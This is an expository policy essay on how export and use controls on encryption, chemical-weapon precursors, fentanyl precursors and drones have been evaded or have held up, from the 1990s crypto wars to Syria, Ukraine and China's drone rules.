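Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had exploited a similar exemption years earlier. The rules allowed the export of one-way hash functions, which compute a fingerprint of a file so that users can check whether it has changed. According to Jarvis and Martin's *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, Bernstein thought this silly and wrote a simple program, Snuffle, that turned an exportable hash function into a cipher. The government would not let him publish it without a licence, so he sued.

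### Strong encryption for banks

Banks were a harder case because they needed strong secrecy and their customers used ordinary browsers. In May 1997 the government announced that it would allow strong encryption for electronic commerce, including home-banking software with keys of any length. The next month Netscape got permission to export a browser with 128-bit encryption for use with certified applications, according to a company statement reposted in *Netscape, 128-bit export* (Glenn, 1997).

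Microsoft's *Server-Gated Cryptography* describes a similar system. The export browser contained strong ciphers but used weaker ones by default. When it connected to a web server, it checked for a certificate, a signed file identifying the server as one that qualified for strong encryption, and switched to 128 bits if it found one. Verisign issued the certificates for Netscape's version, and outside the United States only certified banks could have them.

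To make the bank exemption work, the companies had to give the strong ciphers to every customer abroad and rely on a check in the software to keep them off. Farrell McKay's program Fortify identified the user's copy of Netscape by its size and digital fingerprint, then removed the check by changing the program in a few places. Afterwards the browser used 128-bit encryption with any server that supported it, whether or not the server belonged to a bank. Fortify also worked on the older Netscape browser, which had no bank exemption but contained the same ciphers.

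McKay's version for the new browser, which got around the restriction to approved uses, was available by 14 October 1997, less than four months after Netscape's announcement. He noted that nobody had yet announced an approval for a foreign bank.

The exemption still had some value to the government because few people patch their browsers, and a user who had never heard of Fortify kept sending weakly encrypted data to every site except the bank. In July 1998 the government extended the bank exemption to institutions in 45 countries, almost 70 percent of the world's financial institutions by the Commerce Department's count.

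### Free software and printed code

Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program that encrypted e-mail with long keys, had made these restrictions look rather pointless to privacy activists. Phil Zimmermann released it for free in 1991, in part because Congress was considering a provision that would have let the government recover the plain text of messages. Americans could lawfully give PGP to each other, but sending it abroad without a licence was a federal crime. Someone put it on American internet sites, and it spread quickly around the world.

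US Customs opened an investigation of Zimmermann in 1993. He maintained that he had shared PGP only with other Americans, and it was unclear whether posting software on a domestic site counted as exporting it. In 1996, prosecutors in California announced that they would not bring charges, and gave no reason. By then PGP had spread widely, and a conviction could not have removed the existing copies from circulation.

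Source code could be exported even more easily in a book. In 1994 the engineer Phil Karn asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that prints the source code of several ciphers. The department said he could, but when he asked about a floppy disk with the same code, it refused because it classified the disk as a munition. More than 1,500 copies of the book had already been sold overseas, and readers could type in the code by hand. Karn sued, and a judge in Washington dismissed the case in March 1996.

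Because the export rules restricted source code in electronic form but not in print, PGP's developers published the program's source code as a set of books in 1997 and exported them lawfully. Volunteers in Europe scanned the pages, corrected the errors and built a working international version. The rule delayed the software only by the time this work took. EFF also published the design of its DES-breaking machine only on paper, with worldwide delivery, because putting it on the internet might have been a crime.

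Bernstein's lawsuit challenged the distinction. If source code is speech, then requiring a licence before publication is a prior restraint, which the First Amendment almost never allows. Marilyn Patel, a federal judge in California, ruled in 1996 that source code is speech and that the munitions rules were unconstitutional as applied to it. She reached the same conclusion about the Commerce Department's rules in 1997, but the government obtained a stay while it appealed. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld her ruling two to one. The court then withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing.

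Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to publish encryption programs that he used in teaching, but he lost in the trial court in 1998. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. It did not strike down the old rules, and it sent the case back for reconsideration under the new ones. Courts in different parts of the country had now said that code could be speech, but none had issued a final judgment ordering the government to stop licensing it.

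### Foreign products

Foreign companies could also write their own encryption software. The US government had published DES, so programmers abroad could implement it. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999), a George Washington University survey, counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than in December 1997. The most came from Britain (139), followed by Germany (104). At least 167 of the products offered ciphers stronger than DES, and 512 foreign companies made or distributed encryption products.

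Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned against the controls, paid for part of this survey. The counts don't show how many people used each product. The Commerce Department argued in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption (Section 742.15)* that claims that encryption was widely available abroad were exaggerated, and that American encryption was better overall. Hoffman and colleagues judged the quality to be about equal. The department conceded that few customers evaluate the encryption before they buy, and that some foreign firms used the US controls as a selling point.

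The German company Brokat shows how substitution could work. It offered German banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. In about four years it went from almost nothing to 250 employees and half of the European market for internet banking software, according to a presidential advisory committee whose report Hoffman and colleagues reprinted. By then encryption brought in no more than a tenth of Brokat's revenue, but the weak encryption in American browsers had given the company a way into a much larger business.

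### Key escrow

The government also tried to permit strong encryption while keeping a way to read it. In April 1993 it announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls with a secret cipher designed by the NSA. Under an arrangement called key escrow, two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key and release their halves to investigators with legal authorisation. Key escrow allowed ciphers of any strength, for any use, provided that the government could get the key.

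Virtually all the public comments opposed Clipper. In 1994 Matt Blaze, then at AT&T, found that a user could disable the part that let investigators in and still use the encryption. The administration then proposed that private firms hold the keys, and offered export permission as the reward. The offer of 56-bit exports in October 1996 was part of this plan. More than fifty companies eventually joined an alliance to develop key recovery, but the European Commission rejected the idea in 1997, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development declined to endorse it.

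Jarvis and Martin interviewed about a dozen people from government, industry and privacy groups. They concluded that the decisive factor was the industry's warning that foreigners would not buy products with an American back door. Stewart Baker, the NSA's general counsel in the early 1990s, told them that nobody had examined this claim very closely, though he thought nobody would have believed a market study from the NSA. He also thought companies might have escrowed the keys in each customer's own country.

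### What the January 2000 rules changed

In September 1999 the White House announced that it would lift almost all export limits on retail encryption of any key length. Regulations issued in January 2000 let companies export encryption of any strength to individuals, businesses and other non-government customers outside embargoed countries, generally after a one-time review. A separate exception covered freely available source code, which ended the legal uncertainty around programs like PGP.

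The main remaining restrictions were on government buyers and embargoed countries, so licensing officers now looked at who wanted the product rather than how long its key was. However, encryption has never left the US control list. The list still generally covers products with symmetric keys (the same key encrypts and decrypts) longer than 56 bits, though exporters can ship most of them under an exception after classifying the product themselves or submitting it for review. Some powerful network equipment still needs a licence when the customer is a foreign government.

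### The case for the controls

The people who ran the controls did not think they could keep strong encryption from a determined criminal. Baker told Jarvis and Martin that the NSA knew criminals, terrorists and Zimmermann would write their own encryption software, and expected amateurs to make mistakes it could exploit. He said the agency would gladly have settled for a world in which no company with more than $10 million in annual revenue ever tried to write such software. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the White House committee on encryption, called PGP "background noise" and saw commercial products as the main threat to intelligence gathering.

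PGP's record partly supports them. Even its admirers found it too difficult for ordinary people, and its use remained niche in the 1990s. Most targets of surveillance, like most other people, use whatever software came with their computer. A rule that keeps default encryption weak can therefore help an intelligence agency even when people can easily download a strong alternative.

By this standard, the key-length limit worked for about five years, from Netscape's first browsers with encryption to January 2000. Without the rule, foreigners would probably have received 128-bit encryption, since the American version of the browser offered it at no extra charge. In fiscal year 1998, the Commerce Department received 1,753 licence applications for encryption and denied only 13, but these figures leave out the firms that shipped 40-bit products instead of applying.

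No one outside the agencies knows how much intelligence the delay produced. The delay can't have mattered for most web traffic, because most websites did not encrypt their pages then or for many years afterwards. The Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank critical of the controls, projected in 1998 that they would cost the US economy between $35 billion and $95 billion over five years, but the controls ended before anyone could test the forecast. The National Research Council had taken a middle position in 1996, advising the government to relax the controls step by step but not to abolish them.

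### FREAK and Logjam

A browser and a server begin each secure connection by agreeing on a cipher that both support, so servers in the 1990s had to accept export-grade ciphers or turn foreign customers away. After 2000 the law no longer required these weak ciphers, but many programs and servers kept supporting them.

In March 2015 researchers at Microsoft and at INRIA, the French institute where Doligez had broken the 40-bit key twenty years earlier, disclosed FREAK, a flaw involving another part of the old export limit. A secure connection scrambles data with a secret key and uses a longer pair of public and private keys to exchange that secret. Export rules had limited RSA key pairs to 512 bits. A 512-bit RSA key is much weaker than its length suggests, because an attacker can factor the large number in the public key instead of trying every possible key.

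The attacker sits between browser and server and alters the browser's opening message to ask for an export cipher. The server answers with a 512-bit key. The browser never requested an export cipher and should refuse the key, but a bug in several widely used programs, including Apple's Safari, made them accept it. The attacker factors the key and can then read or change the traffic. The first public factoring of a 512-bit RSA number, in 1999, took 292 computers and a Cray more than five months, not counting preparation. In 2015, factoring one took around seven hours and about $100 of rented computing. Scans by the University of Michigan found that 36.7 percent of web servers with browser-trusted certificates were vulnerable when the flaw became public.

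Logjam followed in May 2015. It used the same kind of downgrade against Diffie–Hellman, a different method of agreeing on a secret key, which also had a 512-bit export version. This time the weakness was in the protocol, so even a browser without bugs was vulnerable. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2015) reported that 8.4 percent of the encrypted sites among the million most popular domains still accepted the export version. Most of these servers used the same 512-bit prime number. After a week of computing on that prime, the researchers could break an individual connection in about a minute.

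## Chemicals since 1997: how the ban and the lists have held up

The Chemical Weapons Convention has worked best on the weapons that governments declared. Eight countries declared about 72,300 tonnes of chemical agents. The United States was the last to finish destroying its share, in July 2023, according to the OPCW (2025), whose inspectors verified the work. Members also declared 97 production plants, of which 74 were destroyed and 23 were converted to peaceful use. UNIDIR (2026) counts 3,518 chemical weapons inspections from 1997 to August 2025. The treaty has 193 members, and only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside it.

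Inspectors see much less of the ordinary chemical industry. In 2024 the OPCW inspected 200 industrial sites, about 4 percent of the 5,072 that were open to inspection at the end of that year. It concentrates on the sites that handle the most dangerous listed chemicals.

| Type of site | Open to inspection | Inspected in 2024 | Average interval at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 chemicals | 28 | 11 | 2.5 years |
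| Schedule 2 chemicals | 229 | 42 | 5.5 years |
| Schedule 3 chemicals | 374 | 10 | 37 years |
| Other plants making organic chemicals | 4,441 | 137 | 32 years |

Before the pandemic, the OPCW made 241 industry inspections a year. The number fell to about 80 in 2020 and 2021. According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session* (2025), it should return to 241 in 2027.

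The 2024 inspections raised no serious doubts about compliance, though 11 found issues that needed further attention and 108 led to requests for fuller declarations. Inspectors took samples on only six visits. The trade records have more problems. For 2023, members declared 807 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals above the reporting threshold, and 567 of them showed discrepancies. Most are probably clerical errors, but a diverted shipment could produce a similar discrepancy.

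Of the treaty's 193 members, 62 still have only a partial national law to implement it, or none at all. By the end of 2024, no member had requested a challenge inspection.

### Chlorine in Syria

Syria joined the Convention in September 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, mostly precursors, all of which had left the country by the end of June 2014. Reports of helicopters dropping chlorine had begun that April. Chlorine became the "agent of choice", according to *The evolution of chemical weapon use since 1990*, a brief by the European Union's security research institute (EUISS).

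This substitution of chlorine for sarin took about seven months from the day Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. The government had to give up its sarin precursors, but it could keep chlorine, which is unlisted and which every country needs to treat water. Under the general purpose criterion, using chlorine as a weapon was as illegal as using sarin.

An OPCW fact-finding mission, set up in 2014, could determine whether a chemical attack had taken place but not who was responsible. A joint UN and OPCW team then received a mandate to name the perpetrators, and it linked the sarin used at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017 to the Syrian government's production method. Russia vetoed the renewal of that mandate in November 2017. In June 2018, the Convention's members voted to create a replacement inside the OPCW, where no country has a veto.

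The new team blamed the Syrian air force for attacks with sarin and chlorine at Ltamenah in March 2017, and for chlorine attacks at Saraqib and Douma in 2018. It also found that the Islamic State had fired mustard gas at the town of Marea in 2015. Because Syria refused to let the team in, the investigators worked largely from interviews, samples, images and expert analysis. But in 2024 the fact-finding mission reported that the evidence was insufficient in three incidents from 2017.

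The Ltamenah report appeared three years after the attacks it described, and the Douma report almost five. In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons it still had, including any chlorine not intended for a permitted purpose. Nobody can check a declaration of chlorine by counting cylinders, because the same cylinder may be intended for treating water or for dropping from a helicopter. Syria did none of what the Council asked, and in April 2021 the OPCW's member states suspended some of its treaty rights, including its vote.

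A clear legal verdict had little effect in Syria because the treaty relies on each government to prosecute crimes on its own territory, and the Syrian government was the offender. It was also fighting for its survival, so it had little reason to care about losing a vote in The Hague. Sanctions binding on every country would have needed the approval of the Security Council, where Russia could veto them. Russia also tended to read the ban as covering only the chemicals listed in the schedules, although, according to the EUISS, it had not read the treaty that way during the negotiations.

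Controlling the supply of chlorine worked better against a group that couldn't make its own. Between October 2006 and July 2007, al-Qaeda in Iraq blew up lorries of liquid chlorine that it had seized on their way to Baghdad's water-treatment plants. The attacks ended after the Iraqi government stopped the deliveries. Stopping deliveries is a serious sacrifice for a city that needs clean water, and it would not have worked against the Syrian state.

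The disarmament of 2013 and 2014 probably still saved lives. Chlorine is far less deadly than sarin, and Syria had lost most of the material it needed to make nerve agents in bulk, though the attack on Khan Shaykhun showed that it still had some.

### The weapons Syria did not declare

The OPCW suspected early on that Syria's declaration was incomplete. From 2014 it raised 26 issues with the government and had resolved seven of them by the end of 2024. Syria amended its declaration 20 times, adding a production plant, four research facilities and work on six more chemical agents. Inspectors knew the figures were inconsistent but could not find the missing weapons.

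That changed when the government of Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024 and the new authorities let inspectors visit sites Syria had never declared. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) lists 26 declared locations and says that more than 100 others may have been involved. In May 2026 a team found dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets. Some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta, according to UN Geneva (2026). UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reported that Russia's delegate at the Security Council questioned how quickly the OPCW seemed to be assigning blame.

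Syria destroyed 42 of its chemical bombs in August 2026. The OPCW's director-general said this was the first verified destruction of declared chemical weapons in the country since 2014, according to *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026), a report by Syria's state news agency. *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (Shatta, 2026) reports that Syria destroyed the first chemical missile in November. CNA's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons* (2026) reported that the government was also preparing a first court hearing for people linked to the old programme.

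Some material may be impossible to recover. In January 2026, inspectors visited sites near Aleppo where 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared, and the Syrian army opened an investigation.

Some leaks were non-commercial. In the case of the hidden stock, a state programme kept weapons it already owned. Other leaks were transfers between states. In 2018 a UN panel monitoring sanctions on North Korea reported dozens of suspicious shipments from the country to Syria between 2012 and 2017. Some contained acid-resistant tiles suitable for a chemical plant.

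### Tear gas in Ukraine

The rule on tear gas is more purely use-based than the rule on chlorine. Police may use tear gas for riot control, but the Convention forbids armies to use the same gas as a method of warfare. By the end of 2024, 137 members had declared stocks of riot control agents. Members do not have to accept regular inspections of these stocks, so the OPCW cannot verify that the stocks remain in police use.

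Ukraine says a toxic chemical was used against its positions near the village of Illinka on 20 September 2024. Ukrainian investigators collected a grenade shell and two soil samples from a trench. An OPCW team checked how they had handled the evidence, and two laboratories separately found CS, a common tear gas, in the samples. Two more OPCW reports, in February and June 2025, confirmed CS in other samples from the front.

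Laboratory tests can identify a chemical but cannot show who threw the grenade. Ukraine had asked the OPCW only to identify the substance, so a national investigation, supported by OPCW expertise, had to determine who was responsible. The investigation blamed Russian troops, and its result became public in November 2026, 26 months after the attack. According to Vivdych's *Ukraine’s own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (2026), the OPCW considered Ukraine's handling of evidence up to its standards. Russia's envoy replied that the 79-page report rested on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel. Thirty-four countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop using tear gas, according to Dunya News' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026).

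Both sides also accuse each other of using chloropicrin, a First World War choking agent listed on Schedule 3. The United States accused Russia of this in 2024, and Dutch and German intelligence repeated the accusation in 2025. The Russian state media report *Россия ждет реакции ОЗХО на нарушения Украиной конвенции о запрещении химоружия* (Aleshin, 2026) relays Moscow's claim that Ukrainian forces used it in January and April 2026. The three OPCW reports on samples from Ukraine confirmed only CS.

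Russia made its own request for OPCW technical assistance in July 2025, but by November the two sides had not agreed on the legal protections an inspection team would need. The OPCW cannot open a case on its own initiative, so even a clear violation cannot be investigated until a member requests it and agrees terms with the OPCW.

### Solvent from Antwerp

Lists worked better in a Belgian case, though only after the goods had shipped. Between 2014 and 2016 three Flemish companies shipped solvents to Syria and Lebanon, including 168 tonnes of isopropanol. Factories use isopropanol in paint and cleaning products, but it can also be used to make sarin. It is not on the Convention's schedules, but since 2013 the European Union had required a licence to export it to Syria at high purity, and the companies had none.

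The Belgian magazine Knack and Syrian Archive, a group that documents the war, revealed the shipments in April 2018 after following up figures in the UN's public trade statistics. Belgian customs had already prepared a prosecution. The companies said that they had not known about the licence requirement and that customs had let the shipments through. In February 2019 a court in Antwerp convicted all three companies and gave two managers suspended prison sentences.

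The prosecutors had to prove only that the goods required a licence and that the sellers had none, not where the solvent ended up or what anyone meant to do with it. The van Anraat and Alcolac cases, by contrast, had depended on what the seller knew or intended. The Belgian rule's weakness was its enforcement at the port. Isopropanol is so ordinary that more than two years of shipments passed without anyone stopping them. No public evidence shows whether any of it reached the weapons programme.

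### Novichok and the time it takes to list a poison

In March 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents the Soviet Union had secretly developed. A British woman died that summer after handling the nerve agent's container. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement.

No Novichok was on the schedules at the time. Western governments had known about these agents since the 1990s but had avoided discussing them at the OPCW, partly for fear of spreading knowledge of how to make them. As with chlorine, the attack was still illegal, but the limits and declaration duties for Schedule 1 chemicals did not apply to Novichoks.

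After Russia and a group of Western states made competing proposals, the members agreed on 27 November 2019 to add several families of these agents to Schedule 1, the first change to the schedules since the treaty took effect. The additions applied from 7 June 2020, 27 months after the attack.

That August, the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight over Siberia. Laboratories working for the OPCW found a nerve agent similar to the newly listed Novichoks but not on the schedules. The update to the list had taken more than two years, and this unlisted relative appeared in a poisoning less than three months later. Whoever chose it may not have been trying to avoid the list, since an assassin breaks the law with any poison. But the case shows that a close variant can easily fall outside a list of chemical families.

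A complete list would probably not have prevented either poisoning. Such attacks need only a few grams, while the declaration thresholds and inspections are designed mainly for industrial quantities.

### Fentanyl and its replacements

Illegal drugs provide a longer record of what happens when governments list one chemical after another. Traffickers have a commercial reason to seek unlisted replacements, and governments publish the dates of their decisions. Fentanyl, a synthetic opioid far stronger than heroin, is the clearest example. For much of the past decade, Chinese suppliers sold the finished drug or its precursors.

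Drug treaties cover the drugs and their precursors separately. A UN commission votes on additions to the lists, and China then has to change its own rules before its police can act against suppliers. The International Narcotics Control Board also keeps a watch list of unlisted chemicals that companies should treat with suspicion, similar to the Australia Group's warning list.

| What was controlled | UN vote | Chinese control in force |
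|---|---|---|
| Two main fentanyl precursors | March 2017 | February 2018 |
| Fentanyl-like drugs as a class | None as a class | May 2019 |
| Three replacement precursors | March 2022 | September 2024 |
| Two further precursors | March 2024 | July 2025 |
| Nitazenes, another family of opioids, as a class | None as a class | July 2025 |

Traffickers switched to replacement precursors faster than the UN and China controlled them. By the spring of 2020, at most about two and a half years after the first UN listing took effect in October 2017, two of the replacements were enough of a problem for the United States to control them domestically. The UN did not vote on them for almost two more years, and China did not control them until more than four years after the United States did. Until then, a Chinese company could often sell a replacement without breaking any Chinese rule that named it.

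Until 2019, China listed finished fentanyl-like drugs one at a time, so a manufacturer could alter a listed drug slightly and sell the new version until officials added it too. China tried to end this practice in May 2019 with a class-wide rule that covers any drug with fentanyl's basic structure and certain kinds of changes, including versions that nobody has made yet. The rule is still a technology-based restriction, but like a purpose test, it does not need an amendment for each new product.

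The class-wide rule reduced direct shipments of finished fentanyl from China, and American officials reported that they almost stopped. But Mexican criminal groups were already making the drug from imported precursors, which the rule did not cover, and they took over most of the American market. Deaths from synthetic opioids in the United States roughly doubled between 2019 and 2022. They then fell sharply, and researchers disagree about how much of the fall is due to tighter control of precursors.

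Suppliers also switched to nitazenes, which the 2019 rule did not cover because they are chemically unrelated to fentanyl. The first of the recent wave appeared in Europe and North America in 2019, around the time the Chinese rule took effect. That is too early for the rule to be the only cause, but nitazenes spread widely in the following years, and China did not control them as a class until July 2025. A class-wide rule therefore forces suppliers to find a different family of drugs, which is harder than altering a molecule but clearly possible.

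In November 2025 China began requiring licences for exports of 13 drug-making chemicals to the United States, Canada and Mexico. Restricting only a few destinations spares most legitimate trade, but brokers can still route shipments through a buyer in another country, as Iraq's did in the 1980s.

Opioids are also a problem for the chemical weapons ban itself. In October 2002 Russian forces pumped an aerosol containing fentanyl-type drugs into a Moscow theatre where militants held hundreds of hostages, more than 120 of whom died. The Convention permits toxic chemicals for law enforcement, so governments disagreed about whether this was lawful. The members did not decide until December 2021 that using such drugs as an aerosol falls outside that exemption. The OPCW has since warned that synthetic opioids are becoming faster, easier and cheaper to make, and that this threatens its ability to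 verify compliance.

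## Drones from 1987 to 2026: range limits, hobby aircraft and wartime supply

When governments first agreed to limit drone exports in 1987, dangerous drones were large aircraft built by military contractors. The limits were based on range and payload, and they held back American sales of large drones for decades. The small camera drones that became popular with hobbyists in the 2010s fall so far below these limits that armies and armed groups could buy them in shops. Governments and manufacturers also restricted where people may fly drones and what they may use them for, but users evaded these rules with altered software and false paperwork. Volunteers also gave drones to armies, and the rules on sellers had not been written to cover these donations.

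### The missile limits

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is a voluntary arrangement among 35 countries. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance*, it aims to limit the spread of missiles and other unmanned craft that could deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Each member licenses its own exporters under common guidelines and tells the others which exports it has refused.

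The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* explains the regime's two categories. A drone that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres is in Category I, and members strongly presume they will refuse to export it. A drone with the same range but a smaller payload is in Category II, and licensing officers decide case by case. Drones that cannot fly 300 kilometres are mostly outside the regime, although US rules apply missile controls to some drones with spraying tanks larger than 20 litres.

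The lower category exists because chemical and biological weapons, unlike nuclear ones, have no substantial minimum weight. The MTCR Handbook's *Other Rocket and UAV Systems* adds that officials must consider how a buyer could trade off payload and range. They therefore can't always classify a large drone from its advertised figures. A drone advertised as carrying 400 kilograms for 600 kilometres might carry 500 kilograms for 400 kilometres with less fuel, which would put it in Category I.

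### A camera drone beside the numbers

The control list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's successor, also restricts drones by endurance, the time they can stay in the air. The law firm WSGR quotes US rules that used the same limits. They covered drones that could fly beyond the operator's natural sight and stay up for an hour or more, or for 30 minutes to an hour if they were designed to take off and fly steadily in gusts of at least 46.3 kilometres an hour.

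The Chinese company DJI is the world's largest drone maker. The table compares two of its camera drones with these limits, using the United Nations' pilot-course slides, *Mavic 3 Enterprise* (2025), and DJI's published figures for the Mavic 4 Pro.

| | Limit | Mavic 3 Enterprise | Mavic 4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 300 km | 32 km | 41 km |
| Payload | 500 kg (Category I) | About 0.135 kg | No figure given |
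| Endurance | 1 hour, or 30 minutes with the gust test | 45 minutes | 51 minutes |
| Wind | Gusts of 46.3 km/h | 43.2 km/h | 43.2 km/h |

The Mavic 3 Enterprise weighs 915 grams and has a maximum take-off weight of 1,050 grams, which leaves 135 grams for attachments. Most hand grenades weigh more than that, but soldiers in Ukraine have still hung them from such drones. The drone's rated payload is about 1/3,700 of the Category I payload limit, and its range is roughly a tenth of the Category I range limit.

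It comes much closer to the Wassenaar limits. Its 45-minute endurance passes the 30-minute mark, and it remains outside the controls only because its wind rating is about 3 kilometres an hour too low. DJI may not have had the rule in mind, and a manufacturer's wind rating may not measure the same thing as a gust test. China belongs to neither regime, so the endurance limits constrained American competitors more than DJI.

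The US government eventually came to a similar view. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* (January 2026) conceded that export controls had "not kept pace" with the commercial market. It let American firms sell drones with less than an hour's endurance to most Wassenaar members without a licence, because foreign companies already sold similar ones widely. The agency expected this change and a further concession for larger drones to reduce licence applications by only 30 a year.

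In August 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security loosened its technology-based restriction on drones by dropping the gust test and raising the national security threshold for endurance from 30 minutes to three hours. American firms can now export drones with less than three hours' endurance and a range below 300 kilometres to most countries without a licence. But the agency also widened its use-based restriction by adding these drones to the list of items that need a licence when the seller knows of a military buyer or use in China and several other countries. According to WSGR, that rule did not previously cover some of the drones.

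Stricter controls remain on short-endurance drones that carry certain thermal cameras, lasers or navigation instruments. The law firm Steptoe quotes the reason, which is that an adversary could otherwise buy a cheap drone for its "easily-removable" equipment. A threshold that considered only the aircraft would have let buyers evade the controls on those parts.

### The same limits, read differently

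The United States got round the missile limits for large military drones by reinterpreting them. Changing the MTCR's text requires its members' agreement, but each government decides how to apply the guidelines. In July 2020 the Trump administration announced that it would treat selected Category I drones with top speeds below 800 kilometres an hour as Category II. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* lists the Predator, Reaper and Global Hawk among the drones affected. Their range and payload were unchanged, but their export no longer faced a presumption of refusal.

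The Biden administration kept this policy. In September 2025 the State Department went further and began treating advanced military drones like F-16s and other fighter jets, which the MTCR does not cover. According to Reuters (2025), this made it possible for Saudi Arabia to buy the more than 100 MQ-9 Reapers it had requested that spring.

Supporters of the 2020 change argued that a rule written for missiles no longer suited drones. New Paradigms Forum's *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* called the regime "gravely out of date" for many drones, which meet its definition of a missile but pose no comparable danger of nuclear attack. American refusals to sell had also left a market for Chinese armed drones, which several Middle Eastern governments bought. Software firms made the same case against encryption controls in the 1990s, arguing that buyers would turn to foreign products.

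The argument is weaker on speed. A low top speed separates a Reaper from most cruise missiles, but it is a poor guide to the harm a drone can do. The Iranian Shahed-136, which Russia has used against Ukrainian cities since 2022, flies at about 185 kilometres an hour with a warhead of around 50 kilograms and a range of well over 1,000 kilometres. Its payload puts it in Category II. Iran is not a member of the MTCR, and Russia, which is a member, received the drones from Iran and then began to build them itself. The other drawback of the American approach is that any member can reinterpret the guidelines in the same way for its own exporters.

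### Rules about flying

Aviation authorities ban drones from the air around airports, government buildings and other sensitive places. These no-fly zones restrict what pilots do, and they apply equally to home-made and bought drones. Enforcing them is difficult because the authorities have to find the pilot, who may be several kilometres away.

Remote identification is meant to help with this. Since September 2023 the United States has required most drones above 250 grams to broadcast an identification number and the positions of the drone and its operator. Full enforcement began in March 2024. The system works like a number plate that police can read from a distance, but someone who builds a drone for a crime can leave the transmitter out.

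DJI drones had long broadcast similar information to make civilian pilots accountable, and the company sold a receiver for it called AeroScope. In Ukraine this was dangerous, because an enemy with the right equipment could find the pilot and shell the position. German researchers showed in 2023 that the broadcasts were not encrypted, so an enemy could read them without AeroScope. Programmers on both sides of the war wrote altered software that removed the broadcasts along with DJI's flight limits.

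DJI also enforced no-fly zones itself, by geofencing. Its software compared the drone's satellite position with a map and prevented the drone from taking off or flying inside a forbidden area unless the user had obtained an unlock. The company extended the system to cover central Washington in 2015, after one of its drones crashed on the White House lawn. American law never required geofencing, and by 2017 a Russian firm was selling modifications that disabled it.

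In January 2025 DJI replaced its American no-fly zones with warnings that a pilot can dismiss, as it had already done in much of Europe. It argued that remote identification now let the authorities enforce their own rules. Days earlier, while the old system was still in force, a small DJI drone had punched a hole in the wing of a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles. Geofencing probably prevented many careless flights near airports, but it depended on a private company being willing to inconvenience its customers.

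### Islamic State's shop-bought drones

Islamic State used small drones first to film and later to bomb. In October 2016 a booby-trapped drone killed two Kurdish fighters in northern Iraq and wounded two French soldiers. During the battle for Mosul that winter, the group dropped grenades from commercial quadcopters, some made by DJI. General Raymond Thomas, who commanded US special operations forces, said in 2017 that about 70 drones had been in the air on one day and that the Iraqi advance had nearly stopped.

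Hobby drones fell below the export-control thresholds, so the group could buy them without evading a control, but it still took some care to hide who was buying. In 2018, Don Rassler of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point traced the purchases using court records and captured documents. Front companies run by Siful Sujan, a Bangladeshi businessman who had lived in Wales, bought drones and parts from at least 16 companies in seven countries. They had goods delivered to Turkey, close to the Syrian border, and group members carried them across. Each supplier saw only a small order from an apparently ordinary technology firm, so it had little reason to be suspicious.

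An American air strike killed Sujan in December 2015, nearly a year before the Mosul campaign, yet the drone attacks increased afterwards. DJI responded in early 2017 by setting no-fly zones over large parts of Iraq and Syria. These could hamper fighters who used new DJI drones with current software, but not those who used altered software, other makers' drones or the fixed-wing models the group built itself. Electronic jamming and the loss of territory probably did more to end the attacks.

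### DJI and China after February 2022

Both armies in Ukraine wanted more camera drones than any terrorist group could have used. In May 2023 the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month.

DJI suspended its business in Russia and Ukraine in April 2022, two months after the invasion, and said it did not want its products used in combat. The suspension covered only its own sales. Dealers elsewhere continued to sell to the public, and buyers carried or posted the drones to the two countries. The New York Times found in Russian customs records that more than $12 million worth of Chinese drones and parts entered Russia in roughly the first year of the war. Ukraine's supply continued too. In September 2023 its prime minister, Denys Shmyhal, said Ukraine was buying 60 percent of the world's Mavics, though he may have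 been exaggerating.

China's government introduced its own controls on 1 September 2023. They combined both kinds of restriction:

- Exporters needed a licence for drones above certain technical limits and for listed parts, including some engines, lasers, cameras and radio equipment.
- They could not export any civilian drone, listed or not, if they knew that the buyer would use it for military purposes.

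A year later China dropped temporary controls on some consumer drones, added more parts to its control list and kept its ban on exports for military use. As written, the ban is about as broad as the general purpose criterion for chemicals, but whether it applies depends on what the exporter knows.

China's customs officers had to enforce these rules against Chinese firms whose best customers were often at war. In July 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese suppliers were shipping engines to IEMZ Kupol, a Russian state-owned arms maker, as "industrial refrigeration units". Kupol put them in the Garpiya, a long-range attack drone modelled on the Shahed. After the United States sanctioned the engine's manufacturer in October 2024, a different Chinese company took over the shipments. Getting round the sanctions took some months at most and required only a different supplier and a false description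 of the goods.

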